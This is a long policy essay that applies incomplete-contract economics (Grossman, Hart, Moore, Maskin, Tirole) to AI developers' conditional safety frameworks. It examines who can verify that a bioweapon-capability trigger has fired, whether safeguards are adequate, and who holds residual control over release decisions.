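# Unverifiable triggers in conditional AI safety commitments: what incomplete-contract theory shows

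## Conditional safety pledges and how they are built

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence publish pledges about models they have not yet built. These pledges are usually conditional. The company promises to strengthen its protections before releasing a model, or to stop work until it can, if the model turns out to have a dangerous ability such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. Developers began to publish such pledges in 2023, and several governments have since based laws on them. In most cases the company itself judges whether the condition has been met.

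In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, Holden Karnofsky described the general form of these pledges, called an if-then commitment. If an AI model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and will delay the model's release or development if the mitigations aren't ready. Karnofsky had worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and writes as an advocate of it.

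Karnofsky's worked example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The condition is that a model can advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his rough estimates, the person probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and a substantial chance might mean more than 10 percent. He does not specify how much damage counts as catastrophic. If a model meets the condition, the developer may release it only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to extract the advice. The developer may store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal its weights (numerical parameters), because anyone who has the weights can remove the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot meet both requirements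 should neither release the model nor keep it.

Such a pledge appeals partly because people who disagree about AI can still accept it. Someone who expects the dangerous capability within a year expects real protections by then, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects to pay for little beyond the testing.

### From one company's policy to law

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states its triggers and the safeguards that go with them, whatever title the company gives it. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories handling pathogens, and committed Anthropic to pause whenever its ability to build larger models exceeded its ability to make them safe. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a beta version of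 its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind had published a Frontier Safety Framework by mid-2024.

The three early frameworks had a similar condition for biological weapons and made rather different promises about it, as the texts that Karnofsky collected for the Carnegie Endowment show:

| Safety framework | Condition | Promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Access to the model would substantially raise the risk of deliberate catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks | Anthropic will secure the weights against non-state attackers, adopt strong measures against misuse, and pause if its safeguards fall behind |
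| OpenAI, December 2023 | The model lets an expert develop a novel threat, or helps anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat | OpenAI will release a model only if safeguards bring its risk score down to "medium", and develop it further only if they bring the score to "high" or below |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | The model significantly enables a non-expert to develop known biological threats | Google DeepMind will choose safeguards case by case; if they are not ready, it will halt development or release, or adopt "additional protocols" |

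Google DeepMind's promise was the loosest of the three because a halt was only one of the company's options. It said it intended to match particular safeguards to particular capabilities in a later version.

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, promised to have safety frameworks ready by the next summit, in France in 2025. They agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, with input from their home governments "as appropriate", and in extreme cases not to develop or release a model at all. They would continue past a threshold "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds", which left the assessment to the companies themselves.

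According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research institute GovAI, legislators have since used the frameworks as a foundation for laws including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Some of these laws require large developers to publish a framework. The frameworks keep changing, and Anthropic completely rewrote its own in February 2026.

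### The five pieces of a pledge

Karnofsky's account covers the condition, the tests, the safeguards and, more briefly, enforcement. It helps to add who decides, which makes five parts: the trigger, the evidence for it, the person or body that decides, the action, and the consequence of not acting. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains all five in one document. The wording below comes from its second version, issued in April 2025, which OpenAI was rewriting by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

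The trigger is the condition that sets off the action. OpenAI uses a capability threshold, a trigger based on what a model can do. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" level when it can give a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in the area, and "counterfactual" means help beyond what that person could have had from the tools of 2021. A higher level, "Critical", covers a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or that could engineer a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention once connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI defines the baseline and the type of person fairly carefully but leaves "meaningful" undefined.

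Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, found the same vagueness in the thresholds of all three early frameworks and explained why it had done little harm up to then. A model that fails easy questions about chemistry and biology is far from the threshold under almost any interpretation. Once models pass the easy tests, developers need harder ones, whose design depends on how they interpret the threshold.

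Evidence is a separate part of a pledge because nobody can observe the trigger directly. The ideal experiment would give ordinary people money and equipment, tell them to make and release a weapon, and let only some of them use the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers use substitutes, which range from laboratory exercises with a harmless pathogen to written questions. OpenAI starts with automated tests. For each test, it sets in advance a score that would suggest a model may have reached the threshold. If its reviewers want more evidence, it adds what it calls deep dives, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous help.

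No test score is decisive on its own. OpenAI states that its determination also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which includes a view on how sound the tests were. There are legitimate reasons for using judgment. A model may do well because it has memorised similar questions, or badly because the testers did not know how to get the best out of it, and OpenAI regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Anthropic's 2023 policy tried to allow for some of this error with a safety margin. The company designed its tests to trigger before a model reached a dangerous ability, aiming for a gap of six times the effective compute (roughly, training computation adjusted for better methods). It tested at every fourfold increase in effective compute, so that a model should not cross the whole gap between tests.

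At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders from several departments reviews the test results. It can find that a model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for more research. It also decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI brings in outside evaluators if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and that their involvement is feasible. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 post, OpenAI described much the same arrangement in weaker words, writing that the advisory group and the board committee "may" review and oversee its determinations.

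A company that judges itself does sometimes reach an unfavorable conclusion. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that, by its own assessment, its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It had never placed a model at that level before.

The action is what the developer promises to do once the trigger has fired. For a model at the High level in biology, OpenAI promises security controls of a matching standard, and safeguards against misuse before it gives outsiders access. For a model at the Critical level, it promises to halt further development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Whether they do is again a matter of judgement,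 and the same advisory group assesses it. OpenAI expects that most releases will need few safeguards beyond those it already has. It therefore has discretion, the freedom to choose how to read a requirement, over both the trigger and the safeguards, so a developer can concede that the trigger has fired and still find that its existing protections are good enough.

The consequence of not acting is the least developed part. Any employee may report a suspected violation, and if OpenAI substantiates the report, it will take "appropriate and proportional corrective action". The passage on noncompliance contains no penalty and gives nobody outside the company a claim. OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI judges the overall risk not to rise meaningfully, publicly acknowledges the change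 and stays more protective than the other developer. This is an escape clause, a term that allows departure from a pledge under stated conditions or in return for a stated penalty. Karnofsky recommended that early voluntary pledges contain one, because a careful developer that stops while a careless one overtakes it may make nobody safer.

### Why a pledge about future AI is incomplete

Suppose a couple hires a builder to put up a house with "good quality materials". The contract fixes the price and the floor plan, but not whether pine is acceptable for the window frames, or what the builder should use if the only maker of the roof tiles goes bankrupt. The couple could pay a lawyer to add clauses, but nobody could list every event in advance, and past some point the extra clauses cost more than they save. Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not settle, in enforceable terms, what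 happens in every situation. In practice, every contract is incomplete to some degree. Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed a theory of incomplete contracts from 1986 onwards, and Hart shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for his work on contracts. They studied what happens in situations the contract does not settle, where somebody still has to decide and the parties can choose in advance who that will be.

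Reading a safety framework as an incomplete contract is an inference from the theory. A framework is not an ordinary contract, because the developer writes it alone and can amend it alone. Anthropic (2026) calls its own a "voluntary framework". But with both frameworks and contracts, someone makes a promise about future circumstances, and someone must later apply its wording to the facts.

A builder knows what a window frame is, but people who write safety frameworks are making rules for models that do not exist yet. They cannot describe the dangerous model, the test that would detect it or the safeguard that would contain it. Some of these gaps are explicit. When OpenAI promised to halt at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, it had no such model and had not worked out what the safeguards would be. It expected to revise the framework before it needed them. Anthropic's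 first policy included a commitment to define further safety levels later.

Other gaps appear only when people try to apply the wording. Anthropic (2026) had to clarify a threshold about AI compressing two years of progress into one, because "progress" could mean either the capabilities of AI systems or the productivity of researchers. The dangers a framework covers can also change. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and split up its model autonomy category, keeping AI self-improvement under close watch and leaving the rest for further research.

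An incomplete promise can still have force. If a builder promises a couple "good quality" timber, they can enforce that promise in court without a definition of the term, as long as a judge can tell sound timber from rotten. In most safety frameworks, however, the developer fills the gaps in its own promise, as if the builder also inspected the materials and the couple could not see inside the walls. If the developer decides whether its own trigger has been met, the pledge may not constrain it.

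There is some evidence that conditional pledges change what developers do. Anthropic reported that its security, trust and safety, red-teaming (adversarial testing) and interpretability teams had to speed up hiring greatly to have the next level of safeguards ready in time. Karnofsky advocated such pledges but did not expect voluntary ones to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he wanted regulation to take over eventually. These observations are compatible because Anthropic was hiring before any trigger had been met, when keeping the pledge cost it salaries. A developer with a finished model, a rival close behind and an ambiguous test result stands to lose the release, and it decides for itself whether the trigger has been met.

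## What it means for a trigger to be observable but not verifiable

An outsider who suspects that a developer has misjudged its own trigger needs evidence that would convince a court or a regulator. Economists call a fact observable if the parties to an agreement can see it, and verifiable if they can prove it to a third party with power to enforce the agreement, such as a court. The game theorists Rubinstein and Wolinsky believed that a 1986 paper by Grossman and Hart was the first to draw this distinction.

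Suppose the couple's contract with the builder forbids pouring concrete in frost. The couple visits the site on a freezing morning and watches the builder pour the foundations anyway. The breach is observable, since everyone present knows that it happened. But if nobody took a photograph or wrote down the temperature, it is not verifiable, because a judge who hears the case two years later has only two conflicting stories.

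*Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (Hart and Moore 1985; later version 1988) models this situation. A buyer and a seller sign a contract for one item before they know what it will be worth to the buyer or what it will cost the seller, both of which depend on things like strikes, wars and exchange rates. The buyer and seller learn these figures before the delivery date, but the court never does. The court can find out whether the item changed hands, how much the buyer paid and which written messages they exchanged. If the sale falls through, it cannot tell whether the seller refused to supply the item or the buyer refused to take it. Leaving the messages aside, the contract can therefore set one price for a completed sale and another for no sale, but not a price that rises with the seller's cost.

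Even so, the buyer and seller benefit from their shared knowledge. Say the contract price is $100, but the cost turns out to be $110 and the item is worth $120 to the buyer. The seller will not deliver at $100, although a sale would leave both better off. In one version of Hart and Moore's model, they revise the price to $110 and the sale goes ahead. The buyer can safely offer $110 because it also knows the cost.

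Economists who call something "observable but not verifiable" usually also assume that no procedure can draw the truth out of the parties, as Tirole (1999) pointed out in *Incomplete Contracts*. In principle a court often could draw it out. Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, describes a scheme for this proposed by Tirole and Eric Maskin. In his example, a power plant buys coal from the mine next door. The mine's manager states her cost, say $100 a ton. The plant's owner may challenge her and claim that the cost is really $80. If he does, she pays a large fine to a third party and gets an offer to sell at $90. If her true cost is $80, she gains by accepting, which exposes the lie, and the owner collects the fine. If her true cost is $100, she refuses, and the owner has to pay a fine himself. The owner therefore challenges only false statements, and the manager does best to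 tell the truth, so the court never has to measure the cost of coal.

Hart knows of no contract that uses such a scheme, and he concludes that people are not rational enough to write one. The scheme also needs a challenger who knows the cost as accurately as the manager does.

Whether a fact is verifiable also depends on the cost of proving it. The law professors Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, call a fact nonverifiable when proving it at trial would cost more than the benefit of having it in the contract. Courts rely on whatever evidence the two sides choose to present. Corrao, Flynn and Sastry (2025), in *Contractibility Design*, give an exact test for such evidence: it proves a breach only if it could not have arisen had the promisor kept the promise. A crack in the couple's wall fails this test because tree roots can also crack a wall, but a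 dated photograph of the builder pouring concrete in the snow passes. For an AI pledge, the test implies that a high score on a biology exam proves little, since a model that falls short of the trigger could also earn one.

### Private information, noise and vagueness

Other things can prevent an outsider from proving a breach, and they call for different remedies.

Sometimes only one side knows the fact, as when the builder puts cheap insulation in the wall and closes it up before the couple arrives. Hart and Moore distinguished this problem, called private information, from their own, in which the two parties may know exactly the same things. An inspection before the builder closes the wall would solve the private information problem.

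Sometimes nobody knows the relevant fact. The builder, the couple and the judge could read every survey of the soil under the house and still disagree about whether the foundations will sink. An extension of Corrao and colleagues' model allows for such noisy evidence. A court that relies on it will sometimes find a breach where there was none and sometimes miss a real one. More disclosure does not help, because the people disclosing the evidence don't know the answer either.

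Vagueness is a separate problem, because everyone may know the facts and still disagree about whether a word applies. Hart imagines that the power plant needs "pure" coal, and that ten years into the contract ash turns out to be the impurity that matters. A chemist can measure the ash and show the result to a judge, but the measurement does not settle whether coal with that much ash is "pure".

Courts routinely handle vague words by picking measurable stand-ins and deciding how much each one counts. Scott and Triantis compare a promise to deliver a widget weighing ten pounds with a promise to deliver one of merchantable quality. For the first promise, the court only has to determine what the widget weighed. For the second, weight is one of several considerations, and the court decides which ones matter. The law article *The Efficiency of Vague Contract Terms* lists the parties' uncertainty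 about how courts will weigh these considerations as a feature of vague terms. A vague promise can therefore be binding, as long as someone other than the promisor does the weighing. OpenAI's "holistic judgment" also involves weighing several factors together, but OpenAI decides how much each one counts.

### Who can see an AI trigger

Models of incomplete contracts usually assume that both parties see the state of the world but the court does not. Comparing this theory with the AI frameworks suggests that AI pledges differ in two ways. The public, which the pledge is supposed to protect, does not see the test results. The developer sees the results but not the dangerous ability itself, so even its best-informed people may not know whether the trigger has been met.

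"Observable but not verifiable" accurately describes an AI trigger only for people inside the company and outsiders to whom it gives access. The buyer in Hart and Moore's model can negotiate a new price because the buyer knows the seller's cost, but members of the public cannot bargain over a test result they have never seen. They also could not act as the challenger in Maskin and Tirole's scheme.

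Staff see the most, though not all of them see everything. The people who run and review the tests know which ones the model passed, how hard the testers tried, and what their colleagues argued about.

Outside evaluators with inside access see what the developer shows them, for as long as the arrangement lasts. Under the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026, the company publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months and may redact passages for reasons such as public safety or intellectual property. In certain circumstances, the policy requires outside experts to review the report with few or no redactions. When Anthropic announced the policy, it said that its current models did not yet require such a review and that it was running pilots.

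Regulators see what the developer publishes plus whatever the law entitles them to demand, so their place in the ranking varies. A regulator with inspection powers could see as much as an evaluator. The public sees only what the developer publishes.

The people who can see the evidence cannot enforce the pledge. An employee may be convinced that a trigger has fired, but can prove it only by taking documents to somebody with power over the company, and the company can then dispute what the documents mean. An outside reviewer can publish a verdict. Readers then know that someone independent looked, but they cannot check the reasoning against passages they are not allowed to read.

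### Serious help toward a biological weapon

The main difficulty with the trigger "the model gives a novice serious help toward a biological weapon" is that the developer itself cannot clearly tell whether it has been met. Anthropic calls its position a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But these tests alone are not enough to argue strongly that the risk is high.

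Anthropic hoped that the thresholds in its first policy, written in 2023, would produce agreement. When a model reached one, Anthropic would adopt stricter safeguards and use its evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. In practice, some models clearly approached a threshold, but Anthropic could not tell whether they had passed it. It adopted the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but because it was unsure, it had only a weak case for persuading others to act.

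This is Anthropic's own account, given while it was explaining why it was loosening its commitments, so it had a reason to stress the ambiguity. But the best public evidence is also ambiguous. In the same month, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported an extensive laboratory trial that Anthropic had supported. Most earlier public studies with human participants had tested whether people could plan a procedure or find information. The few laboratory studies were short or had at most ten participants.

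In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people in the Boston area, most of them undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their five tasks, which included growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a laboratory virus, together resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received no instruction, so they had to work out the methods themselves and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The AI group used the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally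 block dangerous content. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

The trial's preregistered main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference is far too small to show that AI had any effect.

Other results pointed the opposite way, with the AI group doing better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8 percent succeeded against 55.3 percent, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached 21 of them. The researchers then pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely.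 The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which covers everything from lowering a novice's chances by about a quarter to raising them more than two and a half times. The pooled estimate also deserves less trust than the main result, because the researchers turned to this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

The low completion rate is the trial's main weakness. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they got, a trial of this size had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the central tasks. A null result from such a trial is weak evidence that AI does not help.

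The trial also measured something different from what the trigger describes. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and simplified some of the work, which made the task easier than it would be for a real attacker. But participants could not study at home and had only eight weeks, whereas Karnofsky's hypothetical attacker had six months, which made the task harder. Nobody knows how large either effect is.

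The trial provided even less evidence about later models. The models available at the start included Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. The researchers added OpenAI's GPT-5 in the seventh week and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. They published in February 2026, six months after the last session. According to Anthropic, studies of this kind take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case at the frontier. Novices will get better at using AI, and developers will connect models to better tools. Many participants in 2025 had trouble getting accurate answers about DNA assembly, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model.

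A strongly positive result would have stayed relevant for longer. If mid-2025 models had doubled the success rate, a developer could hardly claim that their more capable successors gave no help. A null result is weaker evidence about later models, because the next one may cross the threshold. Developers' reassuring evidence will therefore often be about a model they no longer sell.

Everyone, including regulators and judges, can read this trial, but its results are noisy, and further disclosure would not have removed the noise. Even a precise result would leave room for dispute. If all sides agreed that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, one reader could reasonably call that a modest benefit to people who mostly fail anyway, and another could point out that it means 40 percent more successes if many people try. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful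 help for a novice. OpenAI's framework does not define "meaningful" either, so OpenAI chooses between these readings.

### Adequate safeguards

A developer that accepts that its trigger has fired must still judge whether its safeguards are adequate. On a strict reading, they are adequate if no attacker of the relevant kind will get past them while the model is available. No test can show this directly, because testers can try only some attacks and attackers will keep inventing new ones.

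Developers report how often red-teaming attacks on their models fail, but failed attacks are weak evidence of safety, partly because testing can miss rare successes. If 1,000 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. (The rule of thumb is three divided by the number of attempts.) At that rate, 100,000 attempts by real users would produce about 300 successes, and an attacker who wants one dangerous answer needs only one.

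That calculation also makes the safeguards look stronger than they are, because it assumes that testers attack in the same way as real attackers. Testers may have less time, less skill or a weaker motive, and the developer learns little more from a thousand variations on one bad idea than from the first. Once someone finds a method that works, others can copy it. By Corrao and colleagues' test, a failed attack proves nothing about adequacy, since it could have happened with strong safeguards or with weak safeguards and a poor tester. Anthropic runs a program, with hundreds of participants, that pays outsiders for finding flaws. One of the company's published goals is to develop a red-teaming method that finds more than all the participants together, so it evidently expects to find weaknesses that its present methods miss.

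A successful attack is easier to use as proof, because the attacker can repeat it in front of a regulator. But OpenAI promises only that its safeguards will "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so it can concede one success, fix the flaw and maintain that the risk remains small enough. A promise that no attack would ever succeed would be easy to prove broken, but probably no developer could keep it.

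Whether inadequate safeguards are verifiable also depends on which attackers the developer has in mind. Anthropic designed its current protections against chemical and biological misuse mainly to stop people with relatively modest resources and expertise, and does not claim that they would stop a government. Inadequacy is verifiable when the attackers are the most capable state hackers, because everyone can agree that safeguards would fail against them. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop these hackers' top-priority operations is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. A promise to reach that level before continuing would therefore amount to a promise to stop. For attackers between these two groups, a developer can usually show that it has tried hard, but that does not show it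 has succeeded.

### Five triggers compared

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, is much closer to verifiable. The developer's records contain the figure and an auditor can recompute it, although it measures the danger only indirectly. A reported incident, such as a break-in by an AI system, can also leave evidence outside the developer's control, because the victim has records too, but by then some harm has already happened. A trigger based on faster AI research is harder to verify than either, because the evidence is scattered through the company's daily work and "progress" has more than one meaning.

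The entries here are inferences from how developers test and report. They assume a regulator without special powers of inspection.

| Trigger | Staff | Evaluators with inside access | Regulators | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious biological help | See all the test results, which may not settle the question | See the results the developer shares, and can run some tests again | See published summaries | Sees redacted reports, and trials on older models |
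| Faster AI research | See the change in their own work, but may disagree about how to measure it | See internal records and can interview staff, if the developer agrees | See the company's estimate | Sees the company's estimate |
| Adequate safeguards | Know of failed attacks and unfixed weaknesses, but not of attacks still to come | Know whether their own attacks succeeded in the time allowed | See reported results | Learns of successful attacks if someone publishes them |
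| Training compute | Know the figure | Can recompute it from records | Can check it if the law gives them the records | Relies on the developer's figure or outside estimates |
| Reported incident | See the full logs | See the logs the developer shares | See the report, and can question the developer and the victim | Learns of it if the developer, the victim or a regulator discloses it |

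## Who decides when the agreement cannot settle the question

When nobody can prove whether a trigger has fired, someone still has to decide whether to release the model. Economists call the right to decide whatever an agreement leaves unsettled "residual control". Grossman and Hart based their 1986 paper on this right and tied it to ownership. The owner of a machine may do anything with it that no contract or law forbids, so the owner decides every question the contract missed.

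This right affects what people do long before any dispute. Take the power plant that buys coal from the mine next door. Suppose the mine's manager could spend $30,000 on equipment that makes her coal burn better in this one plant, adding $50,000 to the coal's value to the plant. She and the plant's owner cannot describe the improvement well enough for a court to enforce a promise to pay for it, so they will have to agree on a price after she has spent the money. If they split the $50,000 evenly, she gets $25,000 back and loses $5,000. She expects this and does not buy the equipment, so together they miss a gain of $20,000.

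If she owned the plant too, she would keep the whole $50,000 and would buy the equipment. But the plant's former owner would now work for her. If he thought of a way to improve the boilers, she could refuse to let him try it unless he gave up part of the gain, so he would have less reason to look for improvements. Grossman and Hart concluded that ownership should go to the side whose investment matters more, although the other side will then invest too little.

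In 1990 Hart and Moore extended the theory to firms with many assets and many workers. They treated ownership as the right to exclude others from using an asset. A miner whose skills are useful only with one mine's equipment depends on whoever controls access to that equipment, even if no contract tells the miner what to do.

AI developers own the weights of their models, so by inference a pledge with an unverifiable trigger leaves the decision to the developer, just as a contract that never mentions the boilers leaves them to the plant's owner. An outside evaluator who needs early access to models is in much the same position as the miner, because the developer cannot dictate the findings but can decline to renew the access. In Grossman and Hart's theory, the two sides settle who will own what when they sign, and a side that gives up control can ask for payment. Developers, however, control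 AI triggers because they own the models, and nobody negotiated that control with the public.

### A board that depends on its staff

A person can hold the right to decide and still have little influence on the decision. In 1997, Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the outcome.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose among projects that look alike, some of which would be disastrous. Each can investigate to find out which is which. If the superior finds out, he picks the project he prefers. If he does not, he accepts the subordinate's proposal, provided their interests are reasonably close, because choosing blindly could mean disaster. Suppose the superior finds out in 20 percent of cases and the subordinate in 75 percent. The superior then decides in 20 percent of cases, and the subordinate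 in effect decides in 75 percent of the rest, or 60 percent of all cases. In the remaining 20 percent neither knows enough, and they do nothing. The superior could investigate more often, but a subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to look for a good project.

The model seems to fit a company board that can overrule its staff on whether a trigger has fired, though this too is an inference. OpenAI's board committee, for example, oversees decisions that rest on tests it did not design or run. If a staff summary puts an AI model below the threshold, a director who suspects otherwise has no evidence against it, and overruling the staff would mean blocking a release on a hunch. Aghion and Tirole found that subordinates gain real authority when their superior is overloaded or the decision is urgent. Both conditions apply to a board that meets a few times a year and faces a launch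 date.

Directors could gain real authority by asking for the raw results or hiring their own testers. Whether this reduced initiative, as Aghion and Tirole predicted, would depend on whom the board then overruled. Executives might put less work into proposals they expected the board to reject, while a safety team that had been losing arguments with those executives might work harder if directors could act on its findings.

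### The objection that proof is always possible

Residual control matters in this theory because the parties cannot prove the relevant facts. Maskin and Tirole (1999) challenged that premise in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*. They argued that people who can forecast their payoffs well can also write a contract in terms of payoffs, and fill in the physical details once they know them. The mine's manager made such a forecast when she worked out how the later bargaining would go and declined to invest.

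For example, a buyer will need a good next year that neither side can yet describe. They can still agree that the seller will describe a good when the time comes, and that the buyer will either take it at a fixed price equal to what the right good is worth or refuse it and pay nothing. The seller then gets paid only for offering the right good. By the same reasoning, a safety pledge could still work even if nobody in 2023 could describe the dangerous model or the safeguards it would need.

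The parties must still report the facts honestly. For this Maskin and Tirole rely on games like the one about the cost of coal. Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations*, work through a version with numbers. A good is worth 14 to the buyer if its quality is high and 10 if it is low. Both sides know the quality, but a court does not. They want the buyer to pay what the good is worth, so they agree on these rules:

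1. The buyer reports the quality. If he reports "high", he pays 14 and the game ends.
2. If he reports "low", the seller can let the report stand, in which case he pays 10. Otherwise she challenges it.
3. A challenged buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party and may then buy the good for 6.
4. If he buys it, the challenge succeeds and the seller receives the fine as well as the 6. If he refuses, she pays a fine of 9 to the third party, and each of them has an even chance of getting the good.

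The table gives each side's final gain after a report of "low".

| True value | Seller lets the report stand | Seller challenges, buyer buys at 6 | Seller challenges, buyer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (the report is false) | Buyer 4, seller 10 | Buyer −1, seller 15 | Buyer −2, seller −2 |
| 10 (the report is true) | Buyer 0, seller 10 | Buyer −5, seller 15 | Buyer −4, seller −4 |

If a buyer falsely reports "low" and is challenged, he loses less by buying (−1) than by refusing (−2). The seller can predict this, so she challenges and makes 15 instead of 10. The buyer can predict the challenge, so he tells the truth and ends with 0. If a report of "low" is true, a challenged buyer would refuse the good at 6 and the seller would end with −4, so she does not challenge. Nobody pays a fine in either case. In an AI pledge, the developer's report that a model is below the threshold would correspond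 to "low", and a challenger as well informed as the developer would play the seller's role.

Maskin and Tirole point out that a game can reveal only facts that still affect what the players want. Suppose a widget comes out blue if the worker tried hard and red if he did not, and nobody cares about the color. A contract that mentions color in advance can reward effort, but if nobody foresaw the colors, no later game can make up for the omission. How hard a developer tried to draw out a model's abilities may be a fact of this kind once the tests are over, in which case a framework would have to specify beforehand which testing records the developer must keep.

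### Where the scheme breaks down

The fines deter lies only if the parties expect to pay them. Suppose the buyer has lied about a good worth 14 and the seller has challenged him. If he refuses the good, the contract requires her to give 9 to a third party. Both do better if they renegotiate, trade the good anyway, and split its value of 14 plus the 9 they keep from the third party. With an even split, and leaving aside the fine he has already paid, he gets 11.5 from refusing and only 8 from buying, so he refuses. She ends up with 2.5, when she could have had 10 by not challenging him. She therefore won't challenge, and he can lie safely.

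Hart and Moore found in 1988 that the parties' freedom to cancel a contract and negotiate a new one severely limits the revisions the contract can provide for. In *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), they answered later criticism with a model meant to give incomplete contracts a rigorous basis. Maskin and Tirole list this model among the cases in which the best contract is no contract.

Maskin and Tirole doubted that rational people would be unable to prevent renegotiation. The parties could register their contract publicly and play the game in front of an arbitrator. They could add a clause under which either side collects a large penalty by revealing a secret second contract, so that neither could trust the other not to reveal one. Or the unsuccessful challenger could pay the other party a sum that depends on a lottery. If both dislike risk, they can choose stakes that make the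 gamble worth nothing to the recipient but still a heavy punishment for the challenger. But Maskin and Tirole conceded that renegotiation is widespread in practice, and that economists lacked a theory of why rational people allow it.

The scheme also requires both sides to be certain of the quality and to know that the other is certain. Aghion and colleagues gave each side a signal that is almost always right, with the buyer's the more reliable. Suppose buyers always reported honestly, and a seller who had seen a high signal heard a report of "low". She would conclude that the buyer had seen a low signal and that his was probably correct. If each quality is equally likely and the less reliable signal is wrong about 1 percent of the time, she should put the chance of low quality at about 99.5 percent, so she does not challenge the report. A buyer who has seen a high signal can predict this,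 so he stops reporting honestly, says "low" and pays 10 for a good worth 14. Aghion and colleagues proved that, with signals of this kind, the players' behavior does not approach honesty even as the errors shrink towards zero.

With slightly different errors, the game has another equilibrium, in which the buyer always reports "low" and the seller never challenges. If the seller did challenge, the buyer would infer that she had seen a low signal, and he would refuse the good. Her payoff would then be about −2 instead of 10.

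More elaborate rules do not solve the problem when the price is supposed to depend on quality. The price is supposed to be higher for a good worth 14 than for one worth 10. But a buyer willing to pay 10 for the less valuable good is at least as willing to pay 10 for the better one, and the seller's preferences are the same in both cases. Aghion and colleagues showed that for every goal of this type, and for any game designed to achieve it, some arbitrarily small amount of doubt creates a bad equilibrium.

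People may also fail to play the game as the theory requires. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, tested a version in the laboratory. The good was worth 70 or 20 to the buyer, who paid half the value he reported. The seller could challenge either report. A challenged buyer paid a fine of 25 and was offered the good at a new price, which was 25 if he had reported "low" and 75 if "high". If he refused the offer, the seller paid 25 and lost the good.

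The later stages went almost as predicted. When both sides knew the quality for certain, sellers challenged more than 90 percent of lies and fewer than 5 percent of honest reports. Buyers accepted the new offer after more than 90 percent of lies and always refused it after honest reports. Even so, buyers who knew the good was worth 70 lied more than 30 percent of the time, and about one buyer in ten lied in every round.

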